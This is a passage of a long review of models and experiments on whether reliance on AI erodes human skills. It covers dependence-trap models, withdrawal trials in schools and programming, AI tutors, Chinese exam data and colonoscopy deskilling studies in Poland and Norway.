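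The return to independent work spreads while that average is higher than *b*, because each person who holds out wins over more than one colleague before giving up, and dies out while it is lower. A population of AI users therefore returns to independent work only if *b* is below 0.32. If *b* is between 0.32 and 1, experts would not adopt AI and users would not abandon it. For example, experts would never have adopted an AI whose work is worth half of theirs, but a population that already depends on it could keep using it.

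Without skill loss, the thresholds for adopting AI and for dropping it would both be 1, and people would use AI only when it was worth having. Skill loss changes only the threshold for dropping it.

If people relearn twice as fast, they return whenever *b* is below 0.49. Users who relearn at the original speed keep using an AI worth 0.4, while those who relearn at the doubled speed stop. How fast the skill eroded doesn't affect this threshold, because Lambiotte assumes that everyone's skill has already fallen to zero.

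The faster skills erode, the more easily a population tips into dependence. With AI worth 0.6, Lambiotte finds that a population is balanced between the two outcomes when 71% of people use AI if skills erode at half the speed of learning, 59% if the speeds match and 48% if skills erode twice as fast as people learn them. The speed of relearning determines whether a population can return at all. The two speeds are separate, so someone who knows that a skill fades in three months still doesn't know how long it takes to relearn.

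### Who still has the skill

Two populations with the same number of AI users and the same average skill can have opposite outcomes, depending on which people are skilled. In an example with 100 people, 70 use AI, which is worth 0.6, and 30 work alone. Sixty of the 100 are fully skilled and the rest have no skill. In Lambiotte's simulations, the whole population returns to independent work if all 30 people working alone are skilled, along with 30 of the AI users. If only 15 of those working alone are skilled, along with 45 of the AI users, everyone ends up using AI.

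People copy what they can see, and an AI user's unused skill is both invisible and fading. Lambiotte estimates that in this case a unit of skill held by someone working without AI has about three times the influence of the same skill held by an AI user. This estimate gives some support to the earlier argument about a town where one accountant in ten still works by hand. An accountant who knows how to do the books but always uses the software does much less to preserve bookkeeping by hand than one who practices it.

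An average would not show the difference between the two populations. Lambiotte predicted the outcomes of individual simulations from average skill alone and was right in about 81% to 97% of cases, depending on the settings. When he instead tracked the average skill of each group and the spread of skills among those working alone, he was right in 93% to 98% of cases.

### A few cheap months

Companies often sell new products cheaply at first to win customers. Lambiotte asks how long this introductory period would have to last to change a population permanently. He starts with few people using AI and its value set at 0.6, doubles the value to 1.2 for a while, and then returns it to 0.6.

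If the boost lasts 15 weeks, every simulated population drifts back to working mostly without AI. If it lasts 16 weeks, 30% of them stay on AI, and if it lasts 17 weeks or more, all of them do. They are still using AI 400 weeks later, when Lambiotte's simulations end, even though AI's value returned to its earlier level when the boost ended. When skills erode at a quarter of the speed, the boost has to last about 37 weeks to have this effect. The sharp cut-off at four months depends on these particular settings, so it can't be used to set the length of a real free trial.

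For this calculation, Lambiotte lets people occasionally pick a way of working at random instead of copying someone, because a population of experts would otherwise contain no AI users to copy. The random choices stand for curiosity, newcomers or a tool that is briefly unavailable. They also weaken the trap, because a few people keep working alone and others can copy them. If 2% of decisions are random, the range in which both outcomes are stable shrinks by half, from 0.32–1 to 0.48–0.82.

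The trap also weakens if skilled people get more out of AI. Most of Lambiotte's calculations give every AI user the same payoff, as the worked example with the constant score of 80 did. In a variant, he adds part of the user's own skill to the payoff from AI. This calculation also includes some random choices and a small penalty for using the same tool as everyone else. The range with two stable outcomes is 0.24 wide when skill adds nothing, 0.14 when a fifth of the user's skill is added, and 0.05 when two-fifths is added. It shrinks because people who have lost their skill also get less out of AI, so they lose less by going without it. For a coder who has to check what her assistant writes, this variant is probably closer to the truth than the main model.

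### When everyone's work looks the same

AI-assisted work may lose value as more people produce it. If half the applicants for a job send in the same polished letter, a clumsy but original one may do better. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) includes this crowding in a model very like one that Lambiotte developed independently and published a month later. As AI spreads, skill loss makes it more attractive, because people get worse at working without it, while crowding makes it less attractive.

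In their simplest version, a single number gives the balance:

$$\Gamma = b_h(1-\eta) - c$$

Here $b_h$ is the value of fully skilled work without AI, η is the lowest level to which an AI user's skill can fall, and *c* is the strength of crowding. If Γ is negative, crowding dominates and the trap disappears. The population settles on a stable mixture of AI users and people working without it, or on whichever way of working is more valuable. If Γ is clearly positive, there are two stable outcomes again. With $b_h$ at 1, no floor under skill and crowding at 0.25, people take up AI in large numbers once its basic value passes about 0.925, and give it up only when that value falls to about 0.325.

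Crowding can only help people whose work is worth more when it is different. A novelist might give up AI because everyone else's novels sound like hers. But a client doesn't pay less for a correct tax return because the neighbours' returns look similar, so crowding would not have helped the Finnish accountants.

Making AI's output more varied is an improvement in most ways, but it also removes one of the reasons to stop using AI. In one example, Frigerio and colleagues cut crowding from 0.25 to 0.10. The point at which people adopt AI hardly moves, from 0.96 to 0.95, but the point at which they give it up drops from 0.79 to 0.65, so they stay with a worse product for longer.

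The level at which skill stops declining may matter more than either. Under the same formula, adjusted for differences between individuals, the trap in that example would disappear if constant AI users kept nearly half of full skill. A finding that people get worse with AI is therefore weak evidence that they are trapped. Researchers also need to know how far skill falls before it levels off, which takes a much longer study to measure.

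### People who stick with their choice

The width of the trap in both population models depends on how long people stay with one way of working. Frigerio and colleagues first assume that people switch so often that everyone has roughly average skill. When they drop that assumption and follow each person separately, the range with two stable outcomes shrinks, in one case from 0.33–0.92 to 0.79–0.96. People who work without AI for a long time stay good at it, so their work keeps its value even while average skill declines, and AI users can see that.

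In the model, the gap in skill between the two groups is ρ/(1 + ρ) of the full range, where ρ = 0.69 × *T*/*h*, *T* is how long choices last, and *h* is the time an unpractised skill takes to lose half its strength. Krakauer estimates from an older review of skill-decay studies that *h* is about 48 days for cognitive skills. The gap would then be about 9% of the range if choices last a week and about 72% if they last six months.

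In the example that Frigerio and colleagues use, the trap is almost at full strength at one week and disappears altogether at close to six months. Whether a profession can get stuck may therefore depend on how often its members change their minds about AI. Researchers could find this out from usage records, but they have not yet included it in these models.

Sticking to a choice also has a drawback, because it leaves a population divided between people who are very good at the work and people who can barely do it. A firm might prefer that to having nobody who can do the work, but the employees who can barely do it might not.

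AI use can spread without anyone comparing results. *Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus* (Solé, Ruffini and colleagues, 2026) borrows from epidemiology and sorts people into those who don't use language models, those who do, and those who have become persistently dependent. In its model, use passes from person to person like an infection. The paper also finds tipping points and lock-in, and it proposes reducing transmission. The comparison with infection is a better fit for a workplace where everyone is expected to use the same assistant than for one where people choose for themselves. It also makes the habit sound harmful by definition, but a model of how a habit spreads cannot establish that it is harmful.

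### Unable to relearn, or no reason to

People can fail to return to working without AI because they can't relearn the skill, or because relearning it would not be worth the trouble. "Irreversible dependence" covers both cases, but they call for different responses. Paying for retraining can solve the problem afterwards if relearning is merely unrewarding, but somebody has to preserve a skill in advance if people won't be able to relearn it.

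In Lambiotte's model, anyone who works alone for long enough returns to a skill level of 1. Relearning also benefits users who are prepared to wait. For example, if a user with no skill left goes back to working alone while everyone else uses AI, and AI is worth 0.6, she does worse than her colleagues for about four and a half weeks and better after that. By the eleventh week, she has made up for the earlier shortfall. She is trapped only in the sense that she judges by current results and will probably give up in the first fortnight.

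The time needed to break even grows as AI improves. With AI worth 0.95, the same person would need about 100 weeks. With AI worth more than 1, she would never break even, because her own work would be worth less than the AI's every week for the rest of her career. Her only reason to relearn would then be insurance, in case the AI failed or she needed to check it. People in Lambiotte's model ignore that reason because they compare only what they and their colleagues earn now. Krakauer's separate model of a population includes the losses when a tool fails, but people in it can still get stuck with nearly everyone relying on the tool.

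The case for the other kind of irreversibility comes mainly from Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*. They write skill as *H* and delegation as *D*, and their skill equation is

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta HD$$

The learning term contains *H*, so people with little skill learn slowly. If ε were zero, someone who had lost the skill completely would never regain any of it, even by practising all day. Park and colleagues set ε at 0.01, which allows a very slow start. They conclude that a society that delegates a skill for ten years would need centuries of practice without AI to recover it.

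They write that the irreversibility "is not assumed but emerges mathematically". But the first of the model's three axioms is that learning requires existing capability, and the factor *H* expresses that axiom in symbols. They support the axiom by arguing that nobody can learn calculus without algebra. That is true, but algebra and calculus are different skills. Someone who has forgotten calculus usually still knows algebra, and everyone who has learned calculus started out knowing no calculus.

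Even with the axiom, it is hard to derive a recovery time of centuries from the equation. Park and colleagues give a recovery time of about 78 time units in their main text and about 2,000 in the supplement. Under the equation, a person who starts with no skill and never uses AI again reaches half of full skill in about 92 units. This would take 1,000 units if learning stayed at its initial slow rate, but in the equation it speeds up as soon as a little skill returns. Someone who had kept a tenth of the skill would need about 42 units.

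Recovery to half of full skill takes about 14 units with the same learning rate and Lambiotte's simpler rule, under which practice works as well for beginners as for skilled people. The choice of axiom changes the recovery time by a factor of more than six. People usually relearn faster than they first learned, as Ebbinghaus found, so the simpler rule is likely to be more accurate for an individual and may even overestimate the recovery time.

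Huang and Vishnoi's skill equation also includes a factor of θ, which slows recovery when skill is near zero. They describe the factor as a mathematical choice to keep skill between 0 and 1, and don't claim that people learn this way. Lambiotte's model and the model by Frigerio and colleagues don't have a factor like this and still produce two stable outcomes, so the trap doesn't depend on it.

The axiom is more plausible for a whole society than for one person. An accountant who has forgotten how to calculate depreciation can ask someone who remembers. If nobody remembers, and the textbooks describe rules that no longer apply, people would have to rediscover the skill. Park and colleagues suggest, for roughly this reason, that ε is smaller for institutions than for individuals. Their result depends on the size of ε, but they don't show how small it is for any real institution.

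### What one data point can support

Park and colleagues go further than the others in connecting their model to evidence. They estimate how quickly people forget skills in education, endoscopy, navigation and flying. For each area, they calculate the rate of forgetting from one reported decline and one period of exposure. A 17% decline over four sessions, for example, gives a rate of 0.047 per session.

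Any decline over any period would have given some rate. A straight line or a curve that levelled off after the fourth session would have passed through the same point. The calculation can't show that the equation is right, because no result could have shown it was wrong. Park and colleagues concede that these estimates have "zero degrees of freedom" and say their value lies in applying one structure to several areas. But with a rate chosen separately for each area, that structure would fit four unrelated numbers just as well.

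They also fit the model to 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries in PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, between 2003 and 2022. The fit is close, but it uses only the skill equation, with each country's internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. It leaves out the other half of the model, in which people with weaker skills delegate more. The trap depends on that half, so a country's falling scores could match the skill equation perfectly without anyone there being trapped.

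People are most likely to repeat the paper's figure of about 0.85 for the critical level of AI capability, beyond which human skill collapses. Without random variation, the equations have no such threshold below 1, because people who start out skilled enough can stay skilled. The 0.85 comes from simulations, run for 200 steps, of 100 people who all start with a skill of about 0.8. Where there are two stable outcomes, which one people reach depends partly on their initial skill, so starting everyone at 0.6 or 0.95 might well have given a different threshold.

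Park and colleagues then compare the threshold with AI models' scores on exams and benchmarks, and place GPT-4 at 0.86, just beyond it. The evidence is too weak to date when a real model crossed the threshold, which comes from a simulation and depends on its settings. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is a hypothesis and that current evidence doesn't support the existence of two stable outcomes.

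### Reading models that nobody has calibrated

Lambiotte has not calibrated his model against data either, and Frigerio and colleagues warn against treating their results as forecasts. A hospital or a school can't use the thresholds in these papers to tell how close it is to crossing them. Even where the thresholds are close in value, they don't support one another, because they measure different things. Lambiotte's 0.32 is the value of AI-assisted work compared with an expert's, Krakauer's 0.38 is how available a tool is, and Park and colleagues' 0.85 is how capable a tool is.

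The models show that a trap can form if skills fade with disuse and people with weaker skills rely on AI more, even if nobody is addicted, misled or coerced and everyone does what seems to work. In Lambiotte's model, people keep using the tool after it stops being worth using, because by then it is better than what each of them could immediately do alone. This answers the objection that sensible people would stop at that point.

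Some results also hold, at least partly, across models with different equations. Occasional work without AI helps a dependent population to return in Lambiotte's model, where random choices raise the point of return from 0.32 to 0.48. It also preserves skill in the simulations by Park and colleagues, where losing AI a quarter of the time raises final skill from 0.127 to 0.346. However, Lambiotte's random choices also lead some experts to try AI, which makes a skilled population tip more easily into dependence. The partial agreement gives some reassurance that the benefit of practice doesn't depend on one researcher's choice of formula, but it is to be expected because all the models assume that practice maintains skill. If people who notice their skills slipping tend to practise more, as some of the worried physicians might, then the models' shared assumption is wrong and their agreement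 provides no reassurance.

Evidence that skills fade can't show whether there are two stable outcomes, because skills also fade in the model where a person delegates a fixed share of her work and recovers when the share falls. The two models differ in what happens to people with different pasts. Suppose two groups of equally able trainees get the same AI on the same terms, but one group spends its first six months working without it. If the groups have similar unaided skills three years later, early practice only delayed the decline. If their skills are still far apart and the weaker group also uses AI more, the result would fit the model with two stable outcomes.

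Krakauer proposes a test within one group, in which researchers make a tool steadily more available and then steadily less so. If skills return at the same level of availability at which they vanished, there is no hysteresis. The second half of the test is harder to run, because researchers must take a useful tool away from people and wait to see how they manage without it.

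## Experiments that take the AI away: learning, reasoning and coding

A useful tool is easier to take away from people who have had it for only half an hour, and most experiments on AI and skill depend on this. Researchers randomly assign people to groups, let one group use AI while everyone works on the same tasks, then remove it and test everyone unaided. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference in the final scores probably comes from the AI if the groups are large.

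These withdrawal tests bear mainly on the first condition, that use weakens the fallback. They compare AI users with people who practised alone, so a lower score among AI users could mean either deskilling (they lost the skill) or never-skilling (they never learned it). Researchers can tell the two apart only if they also tested people before they had the AI.

### Mathematics practice in a Turkish school

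*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) describes a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. About fifty classes had four 90-minute sessions each in autumn 2023, covering roughly 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher went over a familiar topic, then the students worked through practice problems and took a closed-book exam on very similar ones.

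The classes differed only in what they used for practice. Some used their books and notes, others had laptops with GPT Base, a chatbot much like the ChatGPT of the time, and the rest had GPT Tutor. Both programs ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, but GPT Tutor also had the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without giving away the answer.

In practice, the classes with books and notes averaged 28 out of 100. Scores were 14 points (48%) higher with GPT Base and 36 points (127%) higher with GPT Tutor. On the exam, the classes that had practised without AI averaged 32. The GPT Base students scored 5 points (17%) lower, and the GPT Tutor students scored almost the same as the classes without AI.

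Five points is about a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread, so the effect is smaller than "17%" suggests. The GPT Tutor result is also less encouraging than it first looks, because students more than doubled their practice scores with it but then did no better on the exam, with a margin of error from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 2.

GPT Base gave the right answer to the practice problems only about half the time. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the working-paper version of the study, checks whether the chatbot's mistakes explain the poor exam results. Students did much worse in practice on the problems that GPT Base tended to get wrong, so they were evidently copying its answers. If they had also learned its faulty methods, they should have fallen further behind on the matching exam problems, but the chatbot's reasoning errors made no clear difference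 to those results. Its arithmetic errors, which were rarer, may have made a small difference.

The more likely cause is that students hadn't worked through the problems. Their most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" Current chatbots make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but students who copy correct answers still miss out on practice.

Students who had used GPT Base didn't think they had learned any less than the others, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought it had improved their exam results. Practice marks also counted towards their grades, so students benefited immediately from copying answers. In *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026), Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, said that the team had tested one tool with fairly simple instructions and that much more work was needed on long-term learning.

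### Fractions and the skip button

Most adults already know how to do fractions, so a trial with adults has a better chance of catching a skill in decline. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online trials of about 15 minutes each, with 1,222 Americans in total. In two of them, people solved fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Roughly half had GPT-5 in a sidebar that already held each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer by typing "answer?". After the practice problems, the sidebar disappeared without warning and everyone had three more problems to do. The third trial used reading-comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, the American college-entry test.

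Liu and colleagues measured persistence by counting how often people pressed a "skip" button. Pay was fixed and wrong answers carried no penalty, so anyone who skipped instead of guessing had chosen not to try.

| Trial | People analysed | Solved (AI / control) | Skipped (AI / control) | Solved, of those attempted (AI / control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fractions trial | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | 71% / 83% |
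| Second fractions trial | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | 79% / 83% |
| Reading trial | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 83% / 90% |

The gaps in problems solved are 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42 standard deviations. The first is probably too big, because Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, and almost nobody with an AI sidebar would solve so few. They excluded 26% of the control group and 3% of the AI users, so they compared nearly all the AI users with the better three-quarters of the control group. In the second trial, they screened people with a short test beforehand. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping became small enough to be due to chance.

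AI users solved fewer problems partly because they skipped more of them and partly because they were less accurate on the ones they attempted (last column). In each trial, the extra skipping was about half as large as the gap in problems solved, so motivation explains at most about half the gap. This estimate is rough, because people who skipped problems might have got them wrong anyway.

Even the loss of accuracy is hard to call deskilling, since people don't forget how to do fractions in fifteen minutes. The control group had just done a dozen problems by hand, so they were warmed up. Participants also saw the correct solution whenever they submitted a wrong answer, and those working alone made more mistakes, which gave them more chances to learn. The AI users may just have been rusty, and a few more problems might have fixed that. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing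 the AI and say they don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days.

In the second fractions trial, 61% of AI users said they had mainly asked for answers. This group solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification and 89% for the few who had ignored the AI. The changes that Liu and colleagues report imply that the answer-seekers had started at about 76% and the hint-seekers at about 71%, so the first group got worse while the second improved. But people chose how to use the AI, so the groups may also have differed in how careful or bored they were, which a first test of three easy problems can't show.

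### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once that none of them had used before. Half had a chat assistant, built on GPT-4o, that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI that covered Trio's concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

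The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives the average quiz scores as 50% with AI and 67% without. This gap and the one in Turkey are both reported as "17%", but the Turkish students scored 5 points lower out of 100 and the developers about 17 points lower. The developers with AI fell furthest behind the control group on finding bugs. The control group had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned to find them.

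No one in the trial knew Trio at the start, and both groups finished knowing more than they began with, so this is never-skilling rather than a loss of skill. The gap still bears on whether the AI users can stop relying on AI. A developer who never learned enough Trio to repair a program during an AI outage is as dependent on the AI as one who learned it and forgot.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they did:

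| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
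| Kept asking it to fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

Most people in the top half of the table learned about as much as developers without AI, who averaged 67%. Only two people clearly beat that average, which is too few to base advice on. The seven who asked about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, so learning the library didn't have to be slow. People also chose their own approach, and those keener to learn may have asked better questions.

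Participants were paid a flat fee and told to finish as fast as possible, which may have made delegation more tempting. But they had to type questions into a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with coding agents, which need less input and which developers now use routinely.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found a similar result in a smaller experiment. The 26 programming students who worked without AI did better on a retention quiz than the 29 who worked with it, both immediately and at a later session. When asked to recall a line of their own code, 24% of the AI group could remember nothing straight after the session and 41% could remember nothing later, compared with 4% of the others both times. That measure is a bit unfair, because students in the AI group may not have written the code themselves. The students without AI had also worked for nearly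 twice as long on one task, 11.4 minutes compared with 5.9.

### Essays, and a result that goes the other way

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays over three sessions. Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 used neither. The ChatGPT group showed weaker connectivity between brain regions and had trouble recalling their own arguments. In a fourth session, some of the ChatGPT group wrote unaided and some of the unaided group used ChatGPT. The brain activity of those who switched from ChatGPT to writing unaided didn't fully return to normal.

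Weaker connectivity during the first three sessions doesn't establish that anyone lost an ability, because people have less to do when software is writing their essay. Only the fourth session tests what happens afterwards, and just 18 people completed it, split between the two directions of the switch. *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2026) argues that the sample is too small for the number of comparisons and that the methods aren't described in enough detail to reproduce. It also found that the study contradicts itself: the former ChatGPT users have the better score for quoting their essays correctly in the results, but the other group has it in the discussion. Given these problems, the study does little more than justify running a larger one.

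A larger trial, without brain recordings, found that AI helped students learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont 35 minutes to study blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. Half could use any generative AI they liked. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, those students averaged 63.5% and the others 56.3%, a difference of 0.28 standard deviations. The AI group was still 3.9 points ahead on a surprise test a week later. Students in that group also wrote slightly better essays unaided.

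The AI group's lead after a week is uncertain. If AI access had no effect, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear about 7 times in 100, and the gap is less than half a question on a ten-question test. Students with AI access also broke the rules more often during the first test, and excluding the rule-breakers lowers the immediate gain to between 0.15 and 0.27 standard deviations, depending on who reported them. Nobody broke the rules in the second session. The trial still provides no evidence that half an hour with a standard chatbot left students worse off a week later.

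Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 other studies and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. Many of those studies tested specially built tutors, so the average isn't a fair guide to ordinary chatbots. But it does mean the Turkish result isn't typical of experiments as a whole.

### Trials of AI tutors

Results are mostly good when software teaches people instead of doing their work. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned people preparing for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains. The study excluded sessions with low effort, very rapid answers or frequent switching between browser tabs. These exclusions make sense for measuring how well a tutor can teach, but they also remove many of the people most likely to use AI as a shortcut.

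*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports trials in England in which a tutoring platform improved written answers in GCSE science, the exams students take at about 16, more than ordinary revision did. Medly, which makes the platform, paid for the evaluation. Some students dropped out, teachers entered the scores themselves, and the follow-up was short, so according to the paper, the results should be replicated before anyone claims that the platform works.

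In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 770 students who took a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. An algorithm chose the difficulty of each student's next problem in one group, while the other group worked through a fixed sequence. The group with the algorithm scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam without AI.

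Both groups had the same chatbot, which mostly withheld answers until students had made an effort, so the trial can't show whether students learn more with a chatbot than without one. It does show that the way a tutor selects problems affects what people can do alone months later. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, notes that the students had volunteered for a course that could help them get into university, and that beginners gained more than students who already knew some Python.

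The closest study to a semester-long comparison with no AI at all is much smaller. UMass Amherst's *One Class Used AI, One Didn't. Their Exam Scores Were the Same* describes two sections of an economics course, one with 29 students who could use AI under guidance and one with 28 who couldn't. The AI section was more engaged and more confident, but exam scores didn't differ. A study with groups this small would probably miss an effect of the size found in Turkey, in either direction.

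### Help with the work, or the work itself

Different amounts of practice explain part of the disagreement. At Middlebury, everyone studied for about 33 minutes, with or without AI, but the students with AI spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. On the programming task, students with AI finished in half the time, so they practised for half as long. Someone who saves 20 minutes on an exercise and spends them on a harder one might learn more overall, but experiments rarely follow people beyond the task, and most students probably spend the saved time on leisure.

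How people use AI also seems to matter. The Middlebury students who had AI do their writing, probably only six or seven people, got much higher marks for their first essays but had no advantage a week later, when they wrote alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. But slow solvers have more reason to ask for help. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, also points out that in several of these trials, researchers decided at random who could use AI, but not how they used it.

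A few researchers have also randomised how people use AI. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that gave everyone the same AI and steered some people towards using it to learn, for instance by withholding answers or requiring notes. In four of the six, those people did better on later tests, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In one of the others, students given written guidance pasted in fewer questions but didn't get higher exam scores. These experiments are the best evidence that differences in learning come from how people use AI, and not just from the sort of people who use it each way.

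Expecting a test without AI might also change how people use it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers on a website that doesn't enforce limits on AI. Those who showed signs of substituting AI for practice tended to improve more slowly, unless they also competed in elite contests that forbid AI. The elite programmers may have practised differently because they knew they would have to compete without AI, or the contests may have selected people who already practised that way. The Turkish students asked for the answers even though they knew they would take an exam without AI an hour later.

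Existing expertise may offer some protection. Contractor and Reyes cite a trial in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Customer-support workers also kept some of their gains from AI during software outages. A senior lawyer can compare the AI's draft with the one she would have written, which is much harder for someone who has never written one.

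### What happens over months

Ordinary schoolwork lasts much longer than any of these experiments, and most of it is unsupervised. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, used 30 months of records on 26,811 secondary students in a county in central China. After six months with AI, students' homework marks were 18% higher and each assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64, but their marks in monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. Over about two years, the losses grew to 24% in high-school entrance exam scores and 18% in college entrance exam scores.

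Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so Strömberg and colleagues compared how each student's marks changed after starting to use it with how marks changed among students who never did. That comparison works only if the two groups' marks would otherwise have changed in the same way. If a student lost interest in school, he might start copying his homework and doing badly in exams at the same time, and both would wrongly appear to be effects of AI.

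The losses are also surprisingly large. The monthly-exam loss of 1.4 standard deviations would put an average student below about nine-tenths of her classmates. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging marks over several subjects narrows the spread, and that the loss is about half as large when measured against the spread in a single subject. Even that is more than three times the effect in Turkey, which is a reason to suspect that something besides AI contributes to the figure.

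The differences among AI users are more persuasive than the overall loss. About four-fifths of them finished their homework exceptionally fast and got high marks for it, and this group accounts for most of the loss. AI users who spent as long on homework as students without AI did almost as well as those students in exams. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) finds a similar pattern in nearly three years of mathematics practice on a commercial website. FutureEd, an education think tank, reports that students' behaviour in that study changed only on problems that are easy to hand to AI, and only when they were unsupervised. So these students could probably still work without AI when they had to.

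### Whether a weaker fallback leads to more use

Reliance entrenches itself only if people who learn less or give up sooner then turn to AI more. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers may change people's sense of how long a task should take, which would make working alone feel like more effort and AI more attractive next time.

Their trials don't test this, because they never gave participants the AI back. Skipping a fraction problem is not the same as asking a chatbot to solve it. A person may skip the problem to finish a survey that pays her the same whether or not she solves it, but she might work for an hour on her own tax return. The fall in persistence makes the third condition more believable, but confirming it would require offering people AI again and counting how many use it.

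More direct evidence is scarce. Four of the developers in Shen and Tamkin's study began by asking the assistant a question or two and ended by having it write all the code. This fits a loop in which reliance leads to more reliance, but the change took less than half an hour, and the developers may have been short of time. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, a quarter or more of the people who were supposed to work without AI secretly used it. That may reflect the incentives of online workers on a fixed fee more than dependence on AI.

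In the Chinese data, the loss in monthly exams was small in the first month and grew to 22% after six. A loop of growing reliance would produce this pattern, because a student who hasn't understood March's algebra will find April's homework harder and have more reason to hand it to AI. Strömberg and colleagues think it more likely that students needed time to learn how to outsource their homework. They asked students how many hours a week they used AI only once, in June 2025, so they can't tell whether falling marks led anyone to use it more.

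The Turkish students' misjudgement may be the most worrying result, because people who don't notice that they have learned less have no reason to cut back on AI. In the Middlebury trial, however, the students who had been allowed to use AI had more realistic expectations of it than those who hadn't. The students who had worked without it thought it would have raised their scores by 25.5 points, more than six times the actual effect after a week. Those who had been allowed to use it guessed 3 points, which was about right.

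### Catching up

A test several weeks later can show whether a gap lasts. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by André Barcaui that found a lasting deficit after students used ChatGPT for coursework. According to Aigazine, a news site, 120 undergraduates took a surprise test after 45 days. But if students don't practise in the meantime, a gap at 45 days doesn't show how quickly they would recover once they did.

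The developers without AI learned the basics of Trio in about 25 minutes, so a colleague who delegated the work could probably pick up this small skill just as quickly whenever she needed it. Shen and Tamkin's result is solid evidence for the first condition but hardly any evidence for the fourth.

Two years of missed schoolwork would probably be harder to make up, because each topic builds on the last. Strömberg and colleagues found, however, that the harm from five months of AI use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% by June 2025, even among students who had adopted it early. Students or teachers seem to have adapted, but they did so while still using AI, so the finding doesn't show whether students recover after stopping.

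Some students also run out of time to learn what they missed. China holds its college entrance exam each June, and universities admit students on that result alone. An eighteen-year-old who discovers in May that she never learned her physics might well master it by Christmas, but that would be too late for the June exam.

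## Field studies of clinicians and other workers before, during and after AI use

Workers are seldom tested without aids, so researchers who want to know how AI affects their skills need a job in which performance is already measured, such as colonoscopy. A doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for growths called polyps while withdrawing it. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer if not removed. Hospitals judge endoscopists by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, because a higher rate is associated with less bowel cancer later. Some hospitals now also have AI that marks anything resembling a polyp in the video.

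### Poland and Norway

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using this kind of AI at the end of 2021. The centres were running a trial in which the AI switched on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience. Their detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

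In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied 13 endoscopists in Norway who performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. They counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. The endoscopist judges the size by eye against an instrument, and this measure doesn't require a laboratory to confirm the type of polyp. The endoscopists' unaided performance did not differ significantly between the first and last phases.

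| Doctors | What counted | Before AI | With AI | Unaided, after AI use began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | Any adenoma | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | Polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
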